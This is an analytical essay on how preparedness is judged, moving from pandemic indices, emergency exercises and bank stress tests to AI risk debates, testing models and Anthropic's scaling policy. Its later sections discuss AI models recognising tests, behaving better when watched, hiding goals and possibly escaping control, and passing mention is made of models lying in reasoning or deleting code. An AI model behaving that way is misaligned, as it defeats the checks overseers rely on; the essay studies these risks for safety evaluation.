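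Researchers still disagree about whether preparedness measures predicted outcomes. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, since published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, repeats that studies have found no association between the two, and argues that inequality is a much better predictor. *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026) blames the early findings on bad data, and advises researchers to look for errors when a result contradicts well-founded expectations. That is sensible only if they search just as hard when a result agrees with their expectations, because otherwise no result could count against the index.

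### Plans and the people who carry them out

The separate parts of the index are more informative than the total. Ledesma and colleagues report how each part correlated with their age-adjusted death ratio. A negative correlation means a higher score went with fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Adequacy of infrastructure | −0.52 |
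| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Rehearsing emergency plans | −0.12 |
| Running an emergency response operation | −0.03 |

These are simple correlations, not adjusted for income. The general quality of a government predicted deaths far better than its preparations for an epidemic did. Risk environment was also the only category that still predicted deaths with all three sets of estimates. The United States ranked first overall but only 30th among 57 high-income countries for risk environment, and its death ratio was the 41st lowest of the 57. The data already showed this weakness, but the makers had averaged it into the overall score with laboratories and stockpiles, where the United States was strong.

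Rehearsing emergency plans had almost no relationship with deaths. A researcher who credits a country for holding an exercise doesn't know whether it was realistic or whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed.

### Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In July 2004, officials from about 50 organisations met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow hurricane pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded the city and stranded a large part of its population. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans.

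Pam's planners foresaw the right kind of disaster but overestimated the death toll. They expected more than 60,000 deaths, but Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, largely because far more residents got out in time. That was partly due to experience with a real storm, Hurricane Ivan, which caused enormous traffic jams in September 2004. Louisiana then rewrote its plan for opening inbound motorway lanes to outbound traffic.

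Much of the work started during Pam was unfinished when Katrina struck. The participants had produced a draft plan by January 2005, and medical teams used parts of it. But the Senate committee that investigated the disaster heard that follow-up meetings were delayed partly because FEMA would not pay participants' travel costs. Officials knew that many residents had no cars but had no working arrangement for enough buses. The main evacuation of the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, began three days after the storm.

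In Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, more than 900 people spent three days managing the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that might kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It warned that, among other weaknesses, social care could not absorb the patients hospitals would need to discharge. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many without a COVID-19 test.

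The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined what had happened between Exercise Cygnus and the pandemic. After the exercise, officials had drafted emergency legislation that became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations were complete by June 2020. The government had paused much of the work because it was preparing for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal. In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry found that the UK had been ill prepared, despite a widespread belief in Britain and abroad that it was among the best prepared countries in the world.

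Cygnus also gave participants no practice at stopping an outbreak, because its scenario started in the seventh week, when influenza was already everywhere. A smaller exercise called Alice, held eight months earlier, had used a coronavirus, and its participants had raised quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. Britain had therefore rehearsed for something much closer to COVID-19, but it built its national plan around influenza.

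In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China reached Chicago, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants could not agree which federal agency was in charge, states competed for scarce equipment, and the country could not make enough masks. A draft report describing these problems is dated October 2019, the same month the index ranked the United States first.

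The final report came out in January 2020, after the virus had arrived, so there was no time to act on it. But the shortage of masks was already known. The government had distributed tens of millions of them from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, added the department's leadership of health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes, citing failings that had persisted for more than a decade.

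These exercises were better forecasts than the index. Each identified particular weaknesses that mattered later, whereas an official could not work out what to repair from a score of 83.5. But these exercises are famous because their warnings came true. Governments hold many exercises, and few people go back to those whose imagined disaster never happened, or those that went smoothly before a real failure. To measure how well rehearsals predict, researchers would need a list of every exercise and its findings.

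The larger problem was that fixing the weaknesses an exercise finds takes money and years, and the officials who took part move to other jobs in the meantime. The Hallett inquiry recommended a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings and an action plan. Britain ran a large one, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. Rerunning the parts that failed would give the best evidence of whether it worked.

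### A bank that passed

Bank stress tests come closer to a real forecast because they produce a number and a pass mark. A regulator invents a recession, each bank calculates what it would lose, and the regulator checks whether the bank would have enough capital left. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses.

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published stress test results for 90 banks. Eight fell short of the pass mark, which was capital worth 5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Dexia, a Belgian-French lender, passed easily with 10.4%. Less than three months later it was collapsing. Belgium bought its Belgian arm for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

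The test left out two risks that mattered for Dexia. It did not include a default by a European government, though investors already doubted that Greece could pay its debts. It also measured capital but not access to cash, which Dexia needed because it had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing that it had to keep renewing.

Suppose a bank owns assets worth 100 and owes 90, so its capital is 10. Lenders who are owed 30 refuse to renew their loans. To repay them quickly, the bank has to sell assets at 20% below their value, so it must sell assets worth 37.5 to raise 30. It loses 7.5, which is three-quarters of its capital. A test that counts only losses from defaults would miss this, because no borrower has defaulted.

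The American test of 2009 had a much better result, even though its scenario underestimated unemployment. The "more adverse" case assumed an average rate of 8.9% that year, and the actual figure was 9.3%. Regulators still found that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a combined $75 billion or so in extra capital. They ordered the banks to raise it, the Treasury stood ready to supply whatever investors would not, and confidence returned. Europe had no comparable common fund in 2011, which gave its regulators a reason to avoid finding too many failures.

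A stress test is therefore only as good as its scenario, and the people who choose the scenario may not want to know the result. Regulators can at least check the method after a recession by comparing predicted losses with real ones. They should also count how many banks passed and then needed rescuing, because a false pass like Dexia's gives lenders an official reason to feel safe, which does more damage than having no test.

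### The disaster that did not happen

Preparation can also look foolish because it prevented the problem. Many twentieth-century computers stored years as two digits, so 1 January 2000 would look like 1 January 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and rewriting the code, at an estimated worldwide cost of $300 billion or more. When the day came, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger was a hoax.

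The sceptics had some evidence from countries such as Italy and Russia, which had done much less and also had few problems. If the danger had been as great as the consultants claimed, these countries should have suffered badly.

There are good but inconclusive explanations for why countries that spent little on the Year 2000 problem coped so well. They often depended less on computers, and they could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for other customers. They could also wait for something to break and then repair it, which was cheaper than checking everything. That would work for a payroll program but would be reckless for a power station. A Senate committee on the problem called its final report, in February 2000, *Crisis Averted*, but it also asked why less prepared countries had done so well.

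The better evidence that the fault was real came from before and after the date. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In the months after January 2000, an uncorrected computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, and so gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

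These cases show that uncorrected programs failed, but not that too many would have failed at once for society to cope. Estimating that would have required leaving a random sample of ordinary systems uncorrected and counting the failures, which nobody did deliberately. A government that prepares for an AI disaster that never comes will be equally unable to tell what would have happened without the preparation, unless it keeps a record beforehand of what failed in its tests and what it repaired.

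### Rehearsing for AI

People who design exercises for advanced AI have to invent the danger as well as the response, whereas hurricane planners can study earlier hurricanes.

Several groups have rehearsed AI scenarios. In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises with companies to develop a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Players take the roles of governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves.

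In 2025 RAND described a series of exercises called "The Day After AGI", in which participants play a president's senior security advisers. In one, they face damaging cyberattacks and have to consider whether AI systems acting on their own are responsible. The right response depends on who or what is behind the attacks. A threat of retaliation might stop a foreign government, and the police might arrest a criminal gang, but neither would help against software that nobody was directing. The exercise is useful even if that particular attack never happens, because a real government would face the same uncertainty in the first hours of an attack.

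Such exercises can test the human side of a response, such as whether officials know whom to call and what the law allows them to do, and whether a company would tell them the truth. They provide almost no evidence about how a future AI would behave, because the designers decide in advance what the simulated AI will do, including whether it escapes control, based on what they already believe.

Real incidents can now serve as a check on exercises. If an exercise held before the Medicare break-in had included a late warning sent to a public inbox, its organisers could point to a success. Organisers could make such checks routine by writing down predictions before an emergency, such as how many hours a government will need to identify the model involved, and later publishing how accurate they were. They should also record whether groups that had rehearsed did better than groups that had not.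 Without that comparison, an exercise mainly makes its participants take a danger seriously.

### What AI readiness indices measure

Several organisations rank countries by their readiness for AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights covered 188 governments in its 2024 index, using about 40 indicators of government policy, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The index mainly assesses how well a government could use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, also from 2024, covers 174 economies and combines digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. Singapore came first in the IMF's ranking and second to the United States in the Oxford Insights ranking.

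These indices mostly measure how well a country could use AI, rather than how well it could limit the harm. A country scores higher for fast internet, many engineers and a published AI strategy. No comparable measure shows how long its hospitals could work without their software, or how quickly a ministry would read a warning. Australia scores well on both indices.

The indices have the same weakness as the health index, since rich and well-governed countries do well on nearly every indicator. Their makers could check, as Jang and colleagues did, whether the scores still predict outcomes among countries with similar incomes. They would first have to choose those outcomes. For the economic half of readiness, they might use productivity growth and how soon displaced workers find jobs. For the other half, they might use losses to AI-assisted fraud and how long it takes to restore a service after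 an AI failure.

Researchers who do this should expect the same problem that confused early studies of COVID-19. A country with good investigators and a duty to report will record more AI incidents than a country where nobody looks, so the best-prepared countries may appear to suffer the most in the first comparisons. Independent audits of a sample of organisations in each country would help to separate real differences from differences in counting.

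### Experiments on a technology that does not exist

An exercise tests officials, but how a society copes with a transformative technology will also depend on how everyone else behaves. Rahwan and colleagues propose studying that behaviour in advance through experiments they call "science fiction science". Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an imagined future and measure what they do in each. The aim is to predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam", a phrase they borrow from the writer Frederik Pohl.

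The simplest experiments describe a technology in words. Others use a mock app, virtual reality or a hidden human operator. In one experiment, volunteers took orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its head automatically, while experimenters watched through cameras and controlled what it decided and said. The best-known of these experiments is the Moral Machine, which collected more than 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Related surveys found that people wanted driverless cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but wanted any car they bought to put its passengers first.

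Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways such an experiment could mislead. Volunteers may not behave as real users will. The experimenters may picture the wrong technology. Surveys some 20 years ago, for example, asked people about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the field developed differently. Or society may change in the meantime, as it did when the pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. More realistic simulations help with only the first problem.

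They therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as a small prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. These limits exclude most of what makes a technology transformative. A volunteer can't spend an afternoon in a simulated society where most work has disappeared and react like someone who grew up there. For AI, they suggest testing narrower uses, such as software that decides which patients a hospital should treat first. But these experiments might all go well without showing what happens when hospitals, employers and schools change together. Even a simulation that includes whole groups can't reproduce an economy with a few hundred people in a laboratory.

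The method does not yet have the record of predictions and results it needs. Rahwan and colleagues describe how the Moral Machine influenced debate and policy, but that influence doesn't show that the method predicts accurately. The driverless car surveys asked what people would buy, but the cars have so far arrived mainly as taxis, whose passengers choose a ride rather than a set of ethical rules. The question about customers therefore remains largely untested.

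Experiments from about a decade ago found that people cooperated less with a helpful machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. The prediction that people will treat AI agents the same way is easier to check, because companies now use these agents to deal with customers. Before the next generation of agents is released, researchers could also seal forecasts based on experiments and ask experts to guess without running any. If the forecasts were no more accurate than the guesses, governments would have little reason to pay for the experiments.

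## What can testing show when a failure could not be undone?

Researchers can compare a readiness score or a rehearsal with what later happened, and improve the next one. After an unrecoverable failure, nobody could learn from the comparison, so people have to judge such a danger beforehand, either by testing something weaker than the real technology or by calculating what the real one would do.

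### A single chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would allow no trial and error in alignment. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a "Before" period, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and an "After" period, when it could do both. People survive to correct mistakes only in the first period, but engineers' safety methods have to work in the second.

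Both the AI's strength and its situation change between the two periods. A weak AI with bad goals gains nothing by rebelling, because it would lose. The book's online supplement, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

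*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics well, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. A method for correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982 controllers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander on Mars that could receive updates by radio. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction.

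These examples show how a careful test can miss something, but Yudkowsky chose missions that failed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, complains in his non-review that the book likewise describes reactors and spacecraft that had accidents without mentioning the many that worked. Having only one chance also does not make failure likely. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, both sides in a war may have only one chance, and one of them often wins. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further argument that people understand AI too poorly to get it right the first time.

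### Could there be several chances?

Barak expects AI to improve continuously and to pass the human level in different skills at different times. An AI with harmful tendencies would then cause increasingly large accidents long before any AI could kill everyone, and people would have better AI to help them respond. He accepts that society might ignore the accidents, but says it would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

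Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, that the claim of a single chance depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not need such a jump. He is right in the narrow sense that, however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity, and nobody will have tested a system in that position before. But the size of the last step matters, because a safety method that has kept working through twenty small improvements deserves more trust at the twenty-first than one tried only on much weaker systems.

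The two sides often answer different questions. Christiano, for instance, has written that researchers will learn a lot about alignment from experiments. Yudkowsky does not deny this, but he doubts that they will learn enough.

The philosopher Toby Ord took an intermediate position in July 2026. He expects AI to help improve itself gradually, with thousands of researchers and AI systems involved, which would let people monitor the work and correct mistakes. He thinks a runaway intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and that even a temporary acceleration could be dangerous. People encountered weak versions of cars and guns first, and learned from accidents they could survive. If AI made five years of progress in one year, society might skip the accidents that would have led to better rules. A model with hidden goals might also build them into the successor it helped design, so one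 undetected mistake could affect a series of models.

If Ord is right, people can partly choose how many chances they get. A slower approach gives them more, provided that failures are visible and somebody acts on them.

### What evidence would separate the two views?

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book does not settle. Much depends on whether AI first becomes able to hide bad goals or to seize control. A commenter on Barak's post supposes that AI can reliably hide bad goals above one level of ability, X, and can seize control above another, Y. If AI reaches Y first, researchers can study AI with bad goals at every level below Y, because it cannot yet reliably hide them. If AI reaches X much earlier, they can study bad goals only in AI below X and must hope that what they learn still holds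 at Y.

This makes a fall in observed failures hard to interpret. If researchers catch fewer models lying, the models may be more honest or better at lying. To help tell which, one team could train a model to hide a goal and ask another team to find it. A drop in caught lies would be more reassuring if the second team kept finding the hidden goals as models became more capable.

Before training their next model, developers could also publicly predict how well each safety method will work on it. A run of accurate predictions across large improvements would support Barak's view. Methods that worked well for years and then suddenly failed would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

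Barak asked his critics what evidence from current AI would change their expectations. One commenter wanted models that almost never do things their developers claim to have under control, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. The commenter would also accept a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. Even this would probably not change the commenter's overall view. Barak complains that no evidence from "Before" could satisfy people who think it will not carry over to "After". His complaint is fair about anyone who is certain of disaster, but none of his own evidence comes from an AI that could win, so it has the same gap.

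### Would the air catch fire?

Physicists working on the atomic bomb had to judge the risk of an irreversible failure without a test. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei in the air can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost heat, the reaction could spread around the world. A small experiment could not settle the question, because only a bomb would heat air that much.

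Hans Bethe and others calculated the answer instead. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, so they compared this loss with the energy that fusion could supply. They concluded that the reaction would die out, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Before the test, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere alight.

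Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in detail in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. Experimenters had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed that air was much more reactive than they thought likely. Even under that assumption, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of only about 1.6 at a temperature far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. They still wanted more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

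This was a sound way to judge the danger because the physicists knew exactly how the disaster would have to happen, and could assume something worse than the truth where they lacked a measurement. Nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence. A developer would need a theory of how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable, and would need to know which assumptions were pessimistic.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

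The ignition calculation was reassuring only if the physicists had not made an important mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

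10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

Calculating an even smaller risk would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same two guesses about mistakes, the total would still be one in a million. Even a proof that the disaster was impossible would leave the total at one in a million, because the proof could be wrong.

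Experts do make such mistakes when the stakes are high. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would add little, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure and that the number of deaths is still in dispute.

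Bravo's designers worked in the same weapons programme that had produced the ignition report, and in the same branch of physics. They understood the basic theory but left an important reaction out of their model. Their mistake makes it hard to believe that the chance of an important omission in 1945 was anywhere near one in a billion. However, their error in the size of an explosion cannot be compared directly with the ignition report's margin of 1.6, which is a ratio of energy loss to energy gain.

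Ord and colleagues look for rough evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of medical research suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Long arguments also have more opportunities for error. An influential safety study for the collider at Brookhaven used about 30 steps to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

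The Brookhaven argument turned out to have a flaw. Collisions like those in the collider happen constantly in space, and the physicists took the survival of planets and stars as evidence that such collisions are safe. But even if the collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was probably still right.

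The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' method is therefore P(X | not A), the chance of disaster when the argument is wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has data on it. If it were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total in the example would be two in a billion. The formula is most useful for showing how much someone must assume about mistakes before accepting a tiny estimate.

A second argument can protect against an error in the first if the two rest on different grounds. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes did not evaporate and were dangerous, those made by natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were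 flawed would be one in a million. Arguments from the same field usually share some assumptions, so the real protection is smaller. Ord and colleagues also recommend setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other.

People sometimes object that this reasoning would forbid everything, because even dropping a pencil has some unknown chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how a falling pencil would end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

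At those higher probabilities, the formula also weakens confident predictions of doom. Suppose somebody argues that superintelligence would kill everyone with 99% probability. If the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. That is well short of the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, but still a terrible risk to take.

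### How much is a pass worth?

Without a reliable calculation, developers of advanced AI have to rely more on tests. In one version of Bostrom's timing model, the decision to launch depends on test results. Nobody in this version knows the chance that the finished system would cause a catastrophe, but it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. If the risk is r, the system passes a test with probability 1 − r.

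After a pass, the planner multiplies the probability of each risk level by the chance that a system at that level would pass, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The seven chances of passing add up to 3.5, so after one pass the probability that the risk is 1% is 0.99/3.5, or 28%, and the probability that it is 99% is 0.01/3.5, or 0.3%. If the system does not change between tests, repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

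| Possible risk | Before testing | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 28% | 35% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 27% | 32% | 35% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 14% | 1% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 14% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** | **9%** |

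In Bostrom's full model, researchers keep making the system safer and test it again each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, so the risk would fall further than the table shows.

The first pass is the most informative because it nearly rules out the worst systems. Later passes add less, and after three there is still about a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20%. The tests are bad at separating moderate risks because systems with moderate risks usually pass. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the system is the safer one by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising those odds tenfold would take 20 passes in a row, which even the safer system would achieve only about 12% of the time.

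Bostrom says the tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones. That would be a useful first check for most products, but when a system might kill everyone, the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk is 800 million expected deaths.

Real tests might be much less informative than those in Bostrom's model, which assumes that a system fails a test exactly as often as it would cause a catastrophe, and that nobody dies when it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build such a test, because a system that cannot yet win against humans has a reason to behave well. Bostrom also treats each pass as independent evidence, but three tests with the same blind spot may provide little more evidence than one.

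### When a model recognises a test

AI models increasingly notice when they are in a test, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have found leading models mentioning this in the reasoning they write before they answer. Models can also distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they thought researchers were testing them. In others, some models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

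A pass is less informative when an AI system recognises the test. Recognising a test does not make the system dangerous, since one that behaves well everywhere may also recognise tests. Suppose, in Bostrom's model, that a system always passes a test it recognises, however dangerous the system is. The average risk after each pass then depends on how often the system recognises tests.

| Passes in a row | Never recognises tests | Recognises a random half of tests | Equally likely to recognise all tests or none |
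|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 39% |

If the system recognises a random half of the tests, more testing still helps, but slowly. In the last column, more testing soon stops helping, because each pass is evidence both that the system is safe and that it can recognise tests. After three passes, there is a 74% chance that it recognises all of them. After ten, the average risk has risen slightly, to 41%, because a perfect record has become more likely to come from a system that recognises every test.

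These figures assume that a model's ability to recognise tests is unrelated to how dangerous it is. But a more capable model is likely to be both better at recognising tests and able to do more harm, so passing a test could provide the least evidence of safety for the models that most need testing.

More realistic tests should help developers detect everyday misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task, which they can also look for in real use. Staging a convincing opportunity to take over the world is much harder. A capable model might treat any such opportunity as fake, and nobody could safely offer it a real one.

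Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is hiding something. This could reveal a danger that the model's behaviour does not, and let researchers fix a problem that would otherwise lead to a failure they could not undo. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work with a good enough theory of how AI thinks. But researchers would have developed the theory on weaker models, and might not know whether it still applied to a much stronger one.

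A failed test is more trustworthy than a pass, because a model hiding its goals has little reason to look dangerous. But if the developer retrains the model until it passes, the test may no longer be informative, because the training may have removed the dangerous tendency or only taught the model to recognize the test. To find out which, the developer needs a different test that it did not use in training.

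## Who could declare a society ready, and by what standard?

Test results alone are not enough to decide whether to go ahead with a technology. Somebody also has to say how small the remaining risk must be, and whether the people exposed to it have agreed. Campaigners, AI companies and governments have all proposed answers for advanced AI, and they disagree most about who should judge.

### Confidence, consensus and consent

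The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, signed by more than 30,000 people, also proposed a lasting test. Developers should build powerful AI systems only when confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and systems with larger potential effects would require more confidence. Outside experts would audit the safety rules, and society would not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But the letter did not specify whose confidence would count once the auditors had reported. The leading developers did not pause, so nobody had to apply the test.

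The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, which more than 100,000 people eventually signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably", so it at least specifies who would judge readiness.

Scientists are a long way from such a consensus, since the median expert in surveys puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. A government could make the condition precise, for instance by requiring nine in ten members of a panel to put the risk below 1 in 1,000. The result would then depend heavily on who was on the panel. Many AI engineers have money at stake in the answer, and many safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried. Panel members would also have to agree about a theory or about evidence from weaker systems,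 since nobody can safely test a finished superintelligence.

Ord's July 2026 case for a moratorium also has two conditions, safety and legitimacy. On safety, he wants people who impose an enormous risk on strangers to meet ordinary standards of evidence. Even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. On legitimacy, he thinks neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide whether to build superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered the question. If less than half of humanity wanted it, he says, building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify.

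Either condition could hold without the other. Experts might agree that superintelligence was safe while most people did not want it, as happened with genetically modified foods, or a majority might want it before it was safe. Legitimacy is easier to measure because pollsters could ask the same question repeatedly in many countries, though the answers would mean less where people are afraid to speak freely. Ord has not settled exactly what the moratorium should forbid, but he mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their yearly growth, and limits on the computing power that AI may use for AI research.

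### A company's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to measured capabilities. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, explains that Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

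On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It explained that capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models become available before such trials finish. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. RAND, for instance, had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

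Ambiguous thresholds are a weak reason to drop the promise to pause. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, and Anthropic says it did so when it added safeguards. A better reason is that one company pausing alone might achieve little. If careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine how fast the technology advances. But every company in a race can use that argument, and it always supports the more profitable choice.

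Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
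| Every rival at that level can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and a rival has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. It describes the situation in which Anthropic considers a pause least useful, which may also be the most dangerous situation.

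Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals would create anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. For some reports on highly capable models, outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic must see nearly everything and publish their opinion, but they cannot block a release.

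Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which does not address the critics' complaint that it is no longer required to.

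The thresholds also matter less if nobody can tell when a model has crossed one. Companies often justify a release by arguing that the risk is below some limit, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out. A benchmark supports that argument only while models fail it, because a pass doesn't show how much more a model could do. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that reaching this judgment required more subjective assessments than it would like.

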